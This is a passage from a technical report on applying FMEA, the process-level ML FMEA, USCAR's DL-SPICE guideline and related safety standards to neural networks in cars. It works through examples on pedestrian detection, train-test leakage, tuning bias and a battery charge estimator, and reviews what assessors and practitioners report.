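| Original plus 5,000 daytime pedestrians | 25% |
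| Original plus 5,000 pedestrians on unlit roads | 12% |

The result would be strong evidence that the missing examples caused about half of the misses. The remaining 12% might come from the camera, or 5,000 examples might still be too few. Developers can investigate by training with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. If the miss rate is still falling at 5,000, more data will probably help. If it has levelled off, improving the camera may be the better investment. Developers can also use these results to justify the number of examples in the dataset requirement.

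Training results also vary by chance because the starting weights and the order of the images differ between runs. If repeated runs on the same data differ by two percentage points, a single pair of runs cannot establish an improvement of one point. Five runs on each of the three datasets would take 30 days on a computing cluster that completes one run every two days. Collecting the images may take longer. If a car meets two pedestrians an hour on unlit roads at night, finding 5,000 takes 2,500 hours of driving. A team could start with 500 and see whether the miss rate begins to fall.

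Synthetic images are cheaper than real ones, but they make a negative result ambiguous. If adding simulated pedestrians to the training data does not reduce the misses, the gap in the data may not be the cause, or the simulation may not look enough like a real unlit road.

In ablation, developers remove a group of examples, retrain the network, and see whether errors increase. They could remove the 950 pedestrians on lit streets at night and measure the miss rate in those conditions. This needs no new driving data, but it only shows that the network relies on examples it already has, which is indirect evidence that missing examples caused errors elsewhere. Each group needs its own retraining, so testing 20 suspected groups with five runs each takes 100 runs.

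The experiment is cleaner for wrong labels because developers can correct them, leave the images unchanged and retrain. If annotators had left wheelchair users without boxes and the retrained network detects them, the missing boxes very likely caused the earlier misses.

Influence estimates try to avoid retraining. They approximate how much the loss L on a test image t would change if developers removed one training image z:

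change in L(t) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training images, ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) contain the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means removing z would reduce the error on t, so z may have a wrong label. An analyst can rank the training images by this value and ask an annotator to inspect the 200 with the lowest values.

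For a network with ten million weights, H has 10¹⁴ entries, so software has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which large networks rarely do exactly. More fundamentally, the formula can only rate images that are in the training set. It may help find a wrong label that led the network to miss a wheelchair user, but it can't reveal that the set has no images of unlit roads.

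One study, described by Abbaspour and colleagues, comes close to such an experiment. It examined nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two datasets used to test networks that draw maps of the road. Their training and test sets often include the same places. When the researchers divided the data so that no place appeared in both, performance fell significantly, and they warn that earlier conclusions about which designs work best may be misleading. Because they changed the split deliberately, this is better evidence than finding an overlap alongside a high score, although the new test locations might also be harder. The study shows that the data distorted the test results, which affects the FMEA's detection rating, but it does not show that the data caused the network to make a particular error.

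Carmakers routinely carry out a looser version of the retraining test. Developers collect wrong predictions and labelling errors from cars in use, correct the labels, retrain the network and install the new version, a cycle that Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel. If the errors become rarer, something in the new data probably helped. But a typical update may change thousands of examples of many kinds, and perhaps the training settings too, so nobody can tell which change worked. Retraining can also affect properties that developers had already verified. For example, the new network might detect more people at night but miss more cyclists by day.

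The Qualcomm case study does not include a causal test. It considers shadows that a network mistakes for obstacles and recommends adding simulated examples to the test set. This would measure the problem, but the network can't learn from test images. Hawkins's team added synthetic rain to the dataset, but he doesn't compare the results with those of a network trained without it.

How much proof a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. A correlation is enough to justify a few night drives, since they cost little and may help. If the developers retrain and the misses disappear on fresh test images, they can close the FMEA row without knowing exactly what caused the misses. They need a controlled comparison if the remedy is expensive or if they want to argue that a gap they leave unfilled is harmless.

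### Whether an explanation method can supply the evidence

Priyadershi and colleagues set a stricter standard in their 2026 rubric for scoring methods that explain a network's behaviour. Under its three data management criteria, a method should identify dataset insufficiencies, show whether the data are complete and representative, and help trace triggering conditions and insufficiencies to dataset requirements. A structural causal model scored 6 out of 6. Among methods without a causal model, the best scored 3 and none fully satisfied any criterion.

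This verdict depends on them interpreting "identification of insufficiencies" in the standards as including which triggering conditions are underrepresented. They also scored the methods themselves, though they plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring and have promised to downgrade any verdict the raters contest.

The comparison scores only explanation methods, so it omits a much simpler tool. An analyst can find the gap in the training data for unlit roads by counting the examples for each condition. A causal model becomes more useful afterwards, for estimating how much of the error the gap accounts for.

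The rubric's data management scores have little experimental support so far. Priyadershi and colleagues altered the images fed to a trained driving model rather than its training data, so their experiment could not show whether a gap in that data caused an error. Their causal model had no links from four of the seven disturbances. They treat this as a possible sign of a data gap, but warn that the effects may simply be weak. A simple comparison of altered and unaltered clips found an effect for all seven. With a less strict statistical threshold, the causal model also included a link from fog to the path, but still none from motion blur, rain or sensor occlusion.

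An analyst who relied on that model might have concluded that rain was harmless. Correlational methods did better as a first screen. SHAP, which ranks inputs by their contribution, placed the active disturbance among the top five in 52.9% of the matched cases where the driving model failed without any change in its stated reasoning. Priyadershi and colleagues accept this use as long as developers do not present the ranking as the main evidence of a cause. Developers could use a SHAP ranking to choose which gap in the training data to fill first, then run a controlled retraining to test whether filling it reduces the errors.

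## Process FMEA of the training pipeline

In the example of the unlit roads, the network missed people because all the night drives had taken place in the city centre. New images and retraining may correct that network, but the next one may have a similar gap if the company keeps planning its drives the same way. Analysts use a Process FMEA to look for such weaknesses in how developers make networks, so its failure modes are the ways a step of that process can go wrong.

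Carmakers first used Process FMEA in manufacturing, where a row might concern a welding robot. TR 5469 also lists it for training networks, but Schmitt and colleagues point out that the document gives little guidance on how to do it. They work mostly at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and at the testing company TÜV Rheinland. In 2025 they published a version for machine learning (ML), the ML FMEA.

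### The eleven steps

The ML FMEA divides development into eleven steps. The possible failures in the table come from the paper, in shortened form.

| Step | What happens | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team defines the problem and the data it needs | Requests come so late that the season has changed |
| 2. Collect data | Test cars and other sources supply recordings | Recordings do not match the intent of the request |
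| 3. Ingest data | Software brings all recordings into one store | Camera and lidar clocks disagree |
| 4. Validate data | The team checks the quality of the data | Nobody notices that a sensor was dirty |
| 5. Preprocess data | Software cleans and scales the data | Wrong scaling distorts the data |
| 6. Train model | Developers choose an algorithm and fit the weights | The network memorises its training images |
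| 7. Tune model | Developers adjust the training settings | The settings are poor |
| 8. Analyse model | Developers study the network's errors | They rely on a single metric |
| 9. Deploy model | Engineers move the network to its intended hardware | The hardware has too little memory |
| 10. Validate model | The team tests the network on unseen data | The test data derive from the training data |
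| 11. Analyse model feedback | The team monitors the network in use | Nobody notices a gradual decline |

In Torc's online presentation *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), four of the paper's co-authors explain that deployment comes before validation because engineers have to reshape the network to fit the vehicle's processor. This in effect produces a new network, which the team must test before release. The paper itself is less clear, because it describes deployment as the point when the network can start making predictions on live data.

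The list has no separate steps for specifying the network's requirements or labelling the data. An older pipeline by Amershi and colleagues, reproduced in *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices* (2024), has both. These omissions are serious for a perception network because many dataset insufficiencies arise during labelling. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) has since added one step for defining the problem and analysing hazards, and another for constructing the correct answers used in training.

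### The columns of the template

Anyone can download the ML FMEA template from GitHub and adapt it. Schmitt and colleagues changed four columns of an ordinary Process FMEA and filled them in.

| Column in the ML FMEA | Matching Process FMEA column, according to the paper | Pre-filled content |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning pipeline step | Process step or function | The eleven steps |
| Potential failure mode of the ML model of interest | Potential failure mode | Failure modes for each step |
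| Potential ML pipeline causes | Potential effects of failure | Causes of each failure mode |
| Current ML pipeline best practice or process control | Current controls | At least one control for each cause |

Eight columns are unchanged: guide words, effect on the higher-level system or customer, severity, occurrence, detection, RPN, recommended actions and owner. Teams have to enter the effects and ratings themselves. The ML FMEA still uses the RPN instead of the newer action priority.

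The third row of the table matches causes with effects, which is almost certainly a mistake. The template already has a separate column for effects, the entries in the column in question are causes, and Schmitt calls it the cause column in the online presentation. A team that relied on the paper could end up with two effects columns and no cause column, which would leave it no basis for the occurrence rating.

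The three published rows for preprocessing illustrate a more lasting problem with the pre-filled entries. Their guide words are "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", and all three lead to the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing". This is a failure of the preprocessing step, although the column heading refers to failures of the model. For "missing", the cause column reads "Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases", which combines a cause with its effect.

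Some controls do not fit their causes either. For incorrect scaling, the template lists automated feature engineering, where feature engineering means designing a model's inputs. This might not reveal a scaling error, and it is barely relevant to a network that learns its own features from pixels. For a wrong choice of algorithm, the paper recommends a systematic search for better training settings, which cannot correct that choice. The presentation has better suggestions, such as training several kinds of model in the same way and comparing them. Teams should therefore treat the pre-filled rows as prompts and rewrite them for their own network.

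### Three rows with ratings

The rows below do this for a network that detects pedestrians. The general causes come from the paper or from a carmakers' guideline discussed below, and the details and ratings are invented.

| | Train model | Deploy model | Validate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide word | Too little | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Failure mode | Network learns too little that applies to new images | Converted network misses pedestrians that the original detected | Test reports a miss rate far below the true one |
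| Effect on the vehicle | Car may hit a pedestrian | Car may hit a pedestrian | Company releases an inadequate network; car may hit a pedestrian |
| Severity | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cause | Training continues for too long | Rounding the weights lowers some confidence scores | Team assigned single frames at random to the training and test sets |
| Occurrence | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Current control | Developers watch the error on images kept out of training | Engineers compare the overall miss rate before and after conversion | An engineer looks through a sample of the test images |
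| Detection | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| RPN | 90 | 180 | 432 |

The training row describes overfitting, in which a network fits its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones. Developers can detect this by calculating the loss on separate validation images during training, and they should stop if that loss rises while the training loss keeps falling. Schmitt and colleagues recommend cross-validation, for example dividing the data into five parts and training five times, leaving out a different part each time. This gives a more reliable estimate of how the network will do on new images, but it takes five times as long, or ten days if one training run takes two.

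The control in the deployment row is weaker than it looks because a small change in the total number of misses can hide a larger change in which pedestrians are missed. Suppose the original network misses 400 of 10,000 pedestrians and the converted one misses 410. The converted network might miss 60 people whom the original detected and detect 50 whom the original missed. If most of the 60 are at dusk, the conversion has created a new weakness. Comparing the two networks' results for each pedestrian would reveal this and might justify a detection rating of 2, which would lower the RPN to 72.

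The validation row has the highest RPN because a random split looks sound. Suppose the images come from 200 drives with 100 frames each, and software assigns each frame to the test set with a probability of 20%. The probability that a given drive has no frames in the test set is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Practically every drive therefore has frames in both sets, and most test frames have a near-duplicate in the training set. The network might miss 1% of pedestrians in this test but 4% on new drives. If the limit is 2%, the company will release a network that it should have rejected.

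The team could assign whole drives to one set or the other and have software reject any split in which a drive appears in both. With occurrence and detection both reduced to 2, the RPN falls to 36. The severity stays at 9 because releasing an inadequate network would be as dangerous as before. But two drives down the same street on the same afternoon could still end up in different sets. The control Schmitt and colleagues recommend, collecting an independent dataset for validation, offers better protection but costs more.

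This leakage has its own row in a Process FMEA, with a cause and an owner, whereas in an FMEA of the network itself it only worsens the detection rating. This is an advantage of analysing the process, because a misleading test can hide many other weaknesses.

Tuning hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose themselves, such as the length of training, can also bias a test. Suppose developers try 50 combinations of settings, each producing a network that misses 4% of pedestrians, and test every network on 1,000 pedestrians. By chance alone, the measured miss rates will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. The best of 50 independent results will be around 2.25 standard deviations below the average, so the best-scoring network will appear to miss only about 2.6%. The effect is smaller if the networks tend to miss the same people, but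 the best network's measured rate will still be too low on average.

The remedy is to keep the test images out of tuning. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes tuning as part of generating the model, using the training data, and evaluating the model's performance as a separate process. The ML FMEA also calls for a separate validation set to assess the tuned model, but if the developers use that set to choose among the 50 networks, they need a third set for the final test.

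### Whether a good process yields a safe network

The ML FMEA rests on an idea from the Torc presentation: "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". Written out in full, the argument has roughly four premises:

1. A network's weaknesses originate in the steps of its development.
2. A team can list how each step may go wrong and why.
3. Controls can prevent these mistakes or reveal them before release.
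4. A network made without such mistakes is safe enough for its purpose.

This approach works even when the network is a black box, and it can lead to a better remedy. The presentation describes analyses under ISO 21448 whose only recommendation is to improve the training data. The developers may already have the right images, and the cause may be a systematic error by the annotators. More images labelled the same way would not help, but an analysis of the labelling process could find the error.

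The last premise is the hardest to defend. Even if a team collects the right images, labels them correctly and trains the network as planned, the network might still miss 12% of people on unlit roads because the camera captures too little light. Engineers have usually shown that a bracket with certain dimensions will carry its load, so a manufacturing process that keeps to those dimensions produces good brackets, but they have no comparable specification for a network's weights.

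Occurrence is also harder to rate than in manufacturing. Factory engineers can count the defective parts among thousands, but developers may train only a few networks a year for release. A mistake in one of these networks affects every car of the model that uses it.

Validation is one of the eleven steps, so the process should stop a network that misses 12% of people from being released. In that case, however, the test result justifies the release, not the quality of the other steps. As the unlit roads showed, that result is also limited to the conditions in the test set.

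Separate rows for each step can also miss problems that arise between steps. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews such dependencies, including "training-serving skew", a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it operates. For example, the training software might scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, while the software in the car leaves them between 0 and 255. Each program could follow its own specification, and the network would still receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. The template includes a cause about integration failures under deployment, but a team would have to think of this mismatch itself.

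Another objection is that much of the template is ordinary good practice. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning experts typically know the controls already, but say that developers use them to fix poor performance instead of planning for safety from the start. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) reports a survey of practitioners in which the most commonly reported problems of method in model creation and training were choosing the algorithm, tuning hyperparameters and optimising performance, all of which resemble entries in the template. But a row such as "suboptimal hyperparameter settings can degrade model performance" applies equally to a network that recommends films. To make it useful for safety, the team would have to name the setting and the kind of error, for example a loss function that gives too little weight to distant pedestrians.

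This vagueness also makes it harder to link a process step to a particular hazard on the road. In the paper, the severity ratings come from the FMEA of the whole system, but a process failure such as poor scaling could lead to several kinds of error or to none. As with the broad safety concerns from Bosch, a cautious team will then rate the severity of most rows 9 or 10. Only the occurrence and detection ratings, for which the team has the least data, will distinguish the rows.

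A team can link process failures to network errors more closely by taking the effects in its process FMEA from its FMEA of the network's outputs. The effect of a badly planned collection route would then be "misses pedestrians on unlit roads", with the severity and measured miss rate taken from the output FMEA. This works well once the team has found the weakness in tests. Before training, the team can only guess which errors a process failure will produce.

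The co-authors present their method as one part of a safety management system and of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In the presentation they say that a team must still do a hazard analysis, and that a safety assessor would not be happy with a Process FMEA on its own. A claim that the network is safe needs both test evidence and an account of the process that produced the network and that evidence.

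This argument is much stronger than the original because it does not need the last premise. In the validation row, for example, a measured miss rate of 1% is weak evidence if the test frames come from the same drives as the training frames. A sound process makes the test results more credible, but it cannot replace them.

The presentation is less consistent about how thorough the controls need to be. Its slides describe a need for a technique that indicates the necessary level of rigour. When a participant asked about this, the speaker replied that the FMEA does not help with that and that the team must define the rigour at the system level. For example, with a target of 10 failures per billion hours, the team would have to check whether its process controls can meet it. Neither the paper nor the presentation gives a way to calculate how much a control such as cross-validation contributes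 to such a target.

### USCAR's guideline for suppliers

Carmakers have also tried to set expectations for the development process without using an FMEA. *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023) is a guideline for perception and planning networks, written for USCAR, the research partnership of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. Its name combines "DL", for deep learning, with Automotive SPICE, a framework for assessing how companies develop software.

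DL-SPICE is a specification template with eleven parts, from the component's name and function to monitoring after release. For each part, the supplier describes what it did and provides evidence, such as dataset statistics, graphs of the training and validation loss, and test results. The carmaker contributes the requirements and explains how the vehicle will use the component. The template has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection. Li and colleagues kept the guideline lightweight because developers and users still have little experience with such components.

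The ML FMEA has an entry for leakage caused by randomly splitting frames, but under DL-SPICE the carmaker might not learn of it. A supplier may describe how it divided its data into training, validation and test sets, but must give details only if the method is non-standard. A random split is common, so the supplier might not mention it. However, DL-SPICE also provides for blind tests on additional data. If the carmaker keeps those images to itself until the test, the supplier cannot have trained the network on them.

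DL-SPICE also gives more detail on deployment. It has one part for generating the code that will run in the car and another for verifying that code after steps such as merging layers or reducing numerical precision. The supplier is supposed to test the code on images from the actual camera and measure any difference from the original network.

The link to the vehicle is also stronger. The supplier must include a diagram of the function that uses the network, such as automatic emergency braking, and the performance measures should be traceable to the requirements of the larger system. Li and colleagues warn that the complete function may not meet its requirements even if the component passed every earlier check, so the supplier and the carmaker test again after integration.

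A carmaker that receives this evidence still has to decide which weakness to address first, and DL-SPICE contains no procedure for that. The two approaches could complement each other. In the training row above, for example, the team gave the control a detection rating of 2 because developers watch the loss on separate images. The loss graphs that DL-SPICE suggests would let the carmaker check whether the developers did so and stopped training in time.

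## What users and researchers report about usefulness

To judge whether an analysis was worth the effort, a carmaker has to compare its results with what the team would have found or done without it. For example, a loss graph can show that developers stopped training in time, but not that they needed an FMEA to think of doing so.

Suppose a team spends 200 hours on an FMEA of a pedestrian detector and lists 60 weaknesses, 48 of which testers already knew about. New tests confirm five of the other 12, and the developers change the training data or the software because of three. The team has then spent 40 hours per confirmed new weakness. That is worthwhile if one of the five would have led to a recall, but not if a day of extra testing would have revealed them all.

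The example covers design changes, effort and hazards that testing missed. A carmaker also needs to know whether different analysts would reach similar results and whether an assessor will accept them.

| Measure | What to count | Published evidence on neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that testing missed | Confirmed weaknesses that no test had revealed | Authors' own examples, mostly without counts |
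| Design changes | Changes to data, software or requirements that follow from the analysis | Authors' own examples |
| Agreement between analysts | Overlap between lists that teams made separately | None known |
| Effort | Hours per confirmed weakness | Authors' remarks; comparisons on other systems |
| Acceptance by assessors | Analyses that an outside assessor accepts as evidence | Assessors' talks; one trial assessment |

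The lack of evidence on agreement matters because the overlap between lists also indicates how many weaknesses every team missed. Suppose two teams analyse the same detector separately, and one lists 30 weaknesses and the other 40. If 20 are on both lists, the teams have found 50 between them. The first team found half of the second team's 40, so if the teams work independently, it probably found about half of all the weaknesses. The total would then be about 60, including 10 that neither team found. Teams that start from the same pre-filled template will tend to overlook the same weaknesses, and the true total will then be higher than this estimate.

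### The ML FMEA in use

The ML FMEA, the Process FMEA for training networks, was still a concept when Schmitt and colleagues published it in 2025. In the online presentation that year, the speakers from Torc said the company had been trying it on a real model for several months. They expected it to work as a checklist and to show which development steps carry the most risk. They also hoped it would give a common vocabulary to developers and safety assessors, who often misunderstand each other. The co-authors were forming a group of organisations to compare experiences, but planned to publish the findings only in general terms to protect members' intellectual property. Outsiders may therefore never see the FMEA rows they would need to judge the method.

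At SAE's World Congress in Detroit in April 2026, Schmitt and colleagues presented a paper on applying the method. The paper adds two steps to it. "Step Zero" puts the problem definition and hazard analysis first, so a team working on a pedestrian detector would establish that a missed pedestrian can be fatal before rating any failure in data collection. Step 5 covers the correct answers for labelled data and the reward signals for reinforcement learning. Teams therefore have a clear place to list failures such as annotators leaving out wheelchair users or a reward ignoring unnecessary braking. The paper illustrates both steps with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot.

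Schmitt and colleagues also wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. For example, if annotators overlook 0.5% of the 200,000 pedestrians in a dataset, each pedestrian is unlikely to be missed, but 1,000 are left unlabelled. One analyst might rate the error's occurrence 3 and another 10. With severity 9 and detection 5, the RPN would be 135 or 450. Several teams would have to rate the same rows separately to show whether the new criteria solve this problem.

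The paper links the documents a team produces in an ML FMEA to requirements in ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083, TR 5469 and UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products. This could save an assessor time, although assessors need not accept the links drawn by the method's developers. The paper also describes ways to adapt the method to aerospace, industrial robotics and defence.

Schmitt and colleagues call the resulting method a "proven, practice-driven methodology", but they are assessing their own work. The abstract contains no count of hazards found, design changes made or hours spent. The applications are good evidence that teams can use the method on different products, and the two added steps suggest that its developers found gaps in the original and filled them. This evidence does not establish whether a team using the method finds more than a team with an ordinary checklist.

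Other analyses have led to more specific changes. For example, Senczyszyn and colleagues added wind to their drone's training, and Abbaspour and colleagues wrote new requirements for their perception module. The clearest measured benefit is the drop in high-severity mistakes that Gao and colleagues report for their traffic sign networks. In each case, the people who proposed the analysis also carried it out and judged the outcome.

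### A trial assessment of a battery estimator

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), of the Swedish research institute RISE, studied how an independent assessor could combine ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, they examined a publicly available research model, developed by others, that estimates the state of charge of an electric car's battery from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. Because the network was a research model, the study tested an assessment procedure and did not approve a product.

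The researchers treated the estimator as a sensor, so they could take its failure modes from a table in Part 5 of ISO 26262: a signal that is out of range, offset, stuck within the valid range, or oscillating. They considered poor or outdated training data possible contributors to these failure modes rather than new failure modes. The ISO list was a workable starting point, at least for a component with one numerical output.

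They then added a simple non-AI monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates, and assigned each safety measure in the table to either the monitor or the network. Engineers can assess the monitor under ISO 26262 alone, so less of the system needs the new methods. However, the network keeps some safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in all of the network's failure modes.

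In each run, the researchers corrupted one of the network's three 64-bit inputs by fixing a single bit at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle. They tested bits 3 to 64 of each input, giving 372 combinations (62 bits × 2 values × 3 inputs), and compared each resulting series of estimates with the series from uncorrupted data. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by the current and then the temperature.

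For bits fixed at 1, the largest deviations occurred at different points of the cycle.

| Input | Bit with the largest effect | State of charge at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 11 | Below about 44% |
| Current | 12 | Above about 72.6% |
| Temperature | 12 | Below 32.9% |

The number format explains much of this. Software scales each input to between 0 and 1, and bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent. For a value between 0.5 and 1, bit 11 is already 1, so fixing it at 1 changes nothing, while fixing bit 12 at 1 doubles the value. Between 0.25 and 0.5, fixing bit 11 at 1 quadruples the value, turning 0.4 into 1.6. The scaled voltage falls below 0.5 as the battery discharges, so a bit 11 fault that was harmless at first becomes serious. The temperature stays close to 1, so only bit 12 affects it.

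An FMEA of this estimator would need a row such as "bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, battery less than half full", because the effect depends on the state of charge. The analyst also could not have ranked the effects by how much the faults distorted the inputs. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, but the temperature faults changed the estimates least. Skoglund and colleagues attribute this to the network's opaque internal weighting of its inputs.

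The results also help in choosing controls, though the paper does not use them for this. A check that rejects inputs above 1 would catch the value of 1.6, but not a voltage of 0.8 that becomes 0.2 because bit 11 is stuck at 0. The monitor might also miss this error if it reads the same faulty voltage signal as the network. In a fault tree, that signal would be a shared cause of a wrong estimate and a failed check.

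The most severe hazard arises when the network underestimates the charge, but Skoglund and colleagues measured the size of each deviation without its direction, so the published figures do not show which faults are dangerous. The training data also came from only six discharge cycles with no charging, although overcharging happens while the battery charges. The researchers consider the results illustrative for charging as well. They have not yet tested the monitor but plan to do so next, and they also want to find out whether training on faulty data makes the network more robust.

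### Missing targets for the component

An assessor who knows how often a network errs still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's method, criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for presupposing that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. ISO/PAS 8800 relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for that breakdown. But ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they identify, which is impossible for a perception system, and ISO 21448 recommends breaking down the target but is vague about how.

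An invented example shows why a supplier cannot fill this gap alone. Suppose the vehicle team accepts one collision with a pedestrian in 10 million hours, and a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 1,000 hours. If every miss leads to a collision, the car may miss only one pedestrian in 10,000. With two perception channels that err independently, each channel may miss one in 100. If shared causes make the second channel miss 30% of the pedestrians that the first one misses, each may miss only about one in 3,000. A supplier's network that misses one pedestrian in 200 would meet the limit in the first case but miss about 15 times too many in the second.

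An FMEA still has some value without such a target. The team can list errors, trace their causes and reduce the most frequent ones, but it cannot tell when to stop. A fault tree loses more of its value, because the analyst cannot work backwards from a tolerable probability. The target for each channel also depends on shared causes that only an analysis can reveal, so in practice the vehicle team has to start with a provisional target and revise it as results arrive.

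Under BMW's framework, the objection applies only to systems that let the driver stop watching the road. When the driver is the fallback, the permitted failure rate can be high enough to test on the whole vehicle. In the framework's example, a lane-keeping system may fail once in 1,000 hours, and about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence. For more automated cars, the linking argument of Salay and colleagues and the fault tree procedure of Dong and colleagues both derive targets for a network. The objection is therefore that ISO/PAS 8800 omits a step developers need, but it does not show that the step is impossible.

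### What assessors accept

O'Brien (2025) describes the same uncertainty from an assessor's side in her slides, *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*. She writes that ISO/PAS 8800 allows new techniques, but that there is no agreement yet on how to meet its requirements or show that AI risk is acceptably low. O'Brien works at exida, a certification company that also employs a co-author of BMW's framework, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

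O'Brien lists seven techniques for checking ordinary software that do not apply directly to typical AI models, including code coverage analysis, unit testing and tracing requirements to their implementation. She proposes other techniques for the safety analysis in Clause 13, including FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks. An assessor who can no longer inspect the code line by line may have to rely more on such analyses.

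exida recommends identifying the factors in the data that most affect a network's behaviour, then checking that the training and test sets cover their full range. One of the statistical techniques O'Brien presents predicts the failure rate in a new operating domain with the same sum that an FMEA team can use for the occurrence rating, exposure multiplied by error probability for each condition. A team that has done this for its FMEA already has much of what O'Brien is looking for. She developed the technique herself, and exida sells analyses, assessments and courses, so her recommendations do not establish what other assessors would accept.

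Assessors have even less guidance for large language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models in vehicles. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment.

### Practitioners' views since 2017

Engineers in Sweden asked many of the same questions before any of these standards existed. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on six workshops with automotive experts in a project that included Volvo's car and truck companies. The participants discussed a camera-based animal detector that should detect animals at dusk without causing the vehicle to brake when none is there. The workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The published findings concern testing and system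 architecture more than FMEA or fault trees, but the participants' questions about ISO 26262 also apply to those methods.

| Question at the workshops | Position since then | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is a network a software unit or a component? | ISO/PAS 8800 uses its own terms, in which a trained model is one kind of AI component | Skoglund and colleagues |
| Can misclassifications count as hardware failures, with the same target values? | ISO 21448 opposes treating functional insufficiencies as equivalent to faults | *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* |
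| What is sufficient test coverage? | Attention has moved from code to coverage of the operating domain, but "enough" is still undefined | O'Brien |
| Which accuracy metrics should requirements contain? | Developers test safety-related performance statistically, against targets that they must obtain elsewhere | O'Brien; *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* |

The participants also did not know how to build a safety case for a system with a neural network. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) later presented a complete one for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency brake, although the brake runs only in a simulator and in a very limited operational design domain. The workshops focused particularly on a "safety cage", which would detect unfamiliar inputs and switch to conventional software. The monitor in the battery study is a simpler version of such a cage.

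Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries in the summer of 2017, 20 of them in the automotive industry. Twenty-nine said their organisations found features based on machine learning particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. One railway tester predicted that traceability during root cause analysis would be critical. The respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising solution, process guidelines the second least promising and probabilistic methods the least. Yet BMW has since built its framework on probabilistic methods, and the ML FMEA is a process guideline. The survey is of limited use for predicting what works, because the researchers recruited largely through their own network and LinkedIn, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning.

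More recent interviews have mostly been about data. Saeeda and colleagues asked practitioners about annotation errors, and *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) reports on interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, most of them working on automotive and other safety-critical AI. The listed roles include machine learning engineers, data architects and a quality lead, but no safety engineer. Analysts can use such studies to identify errors to put in an FMEA. To find out whether an FMEA would have caught those errors earlier, researchers would have to interview the people who carry out the analyses.

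In the position paper *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong (2025) argues that developers of products with machine learning rarely use FMEA or STPA, mainly because the methods depend on highly experienced safety experts and take a lot of time and labour. Hong proposes using language models to automate part of STPA, with people overseeing the critical steps. The claim about rare use applies less to carmakers, who have used FMEA for decades, but their shortage of experts may be worse if an analyst needs to understand both brakes and neural networks.

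### Comparisons between methods

No published experiment appears to have compared FMEA, HAZOP and STPA on the same neural network with separate groups of analysts. The available comparisons either examined other systems or had the same people apply several methods.

The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* advises against relying on FMEA for the hazard analysis of a whole automated vehicle. ISO 26262 suggests FMEA for this purpose, along with brainstorming, checklists and field studies, but according to the York guidance none of these has proved particularly effective, mainly because automated cars face so many different situations. It lists HAZOP and STPA as the most common choices. The criticism of FMEA does not apply to an FMEA of a network's outputs, which starts once the vehicle's hazards are known.

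*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) compared FMVEA, a variant of FMEA that includes security, with an extended STPA and a method called CHASSIS. The extended STPA and CHASSIS could take more time than FMVEA but could also help analysts find more hazards. A carmaker cannot tell which method gives better value without knowing how many hours it takes to find each additional hazard. The study found weaknesses in all three methods and proposes combining them.

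*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* concerns automatic emergency brakes in cars. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how normal variations in several functions can combine to cause an accident. The comparison covers the braking system, so it doesn't show how the methods would perform on a neural network inside it.

The best-documented comparison on machine learning, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), concerns networks that generate images from text. It applied both FMEA and STPA to three parts of the development process, using the same interviews and workshops as input. One researcher led all the analyses, and three co-authors commented on them. What she learned from one method could therefore have influenced her results with the other, and any difference could reflect her skill as much as the method. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) draws on a similar comparison.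 It concludes that STPA gives more structure to the search for sources of harm and takes better account of context, such as how a company organises development. The practitioners consulted for it particularly liked that STPA starts from harms.

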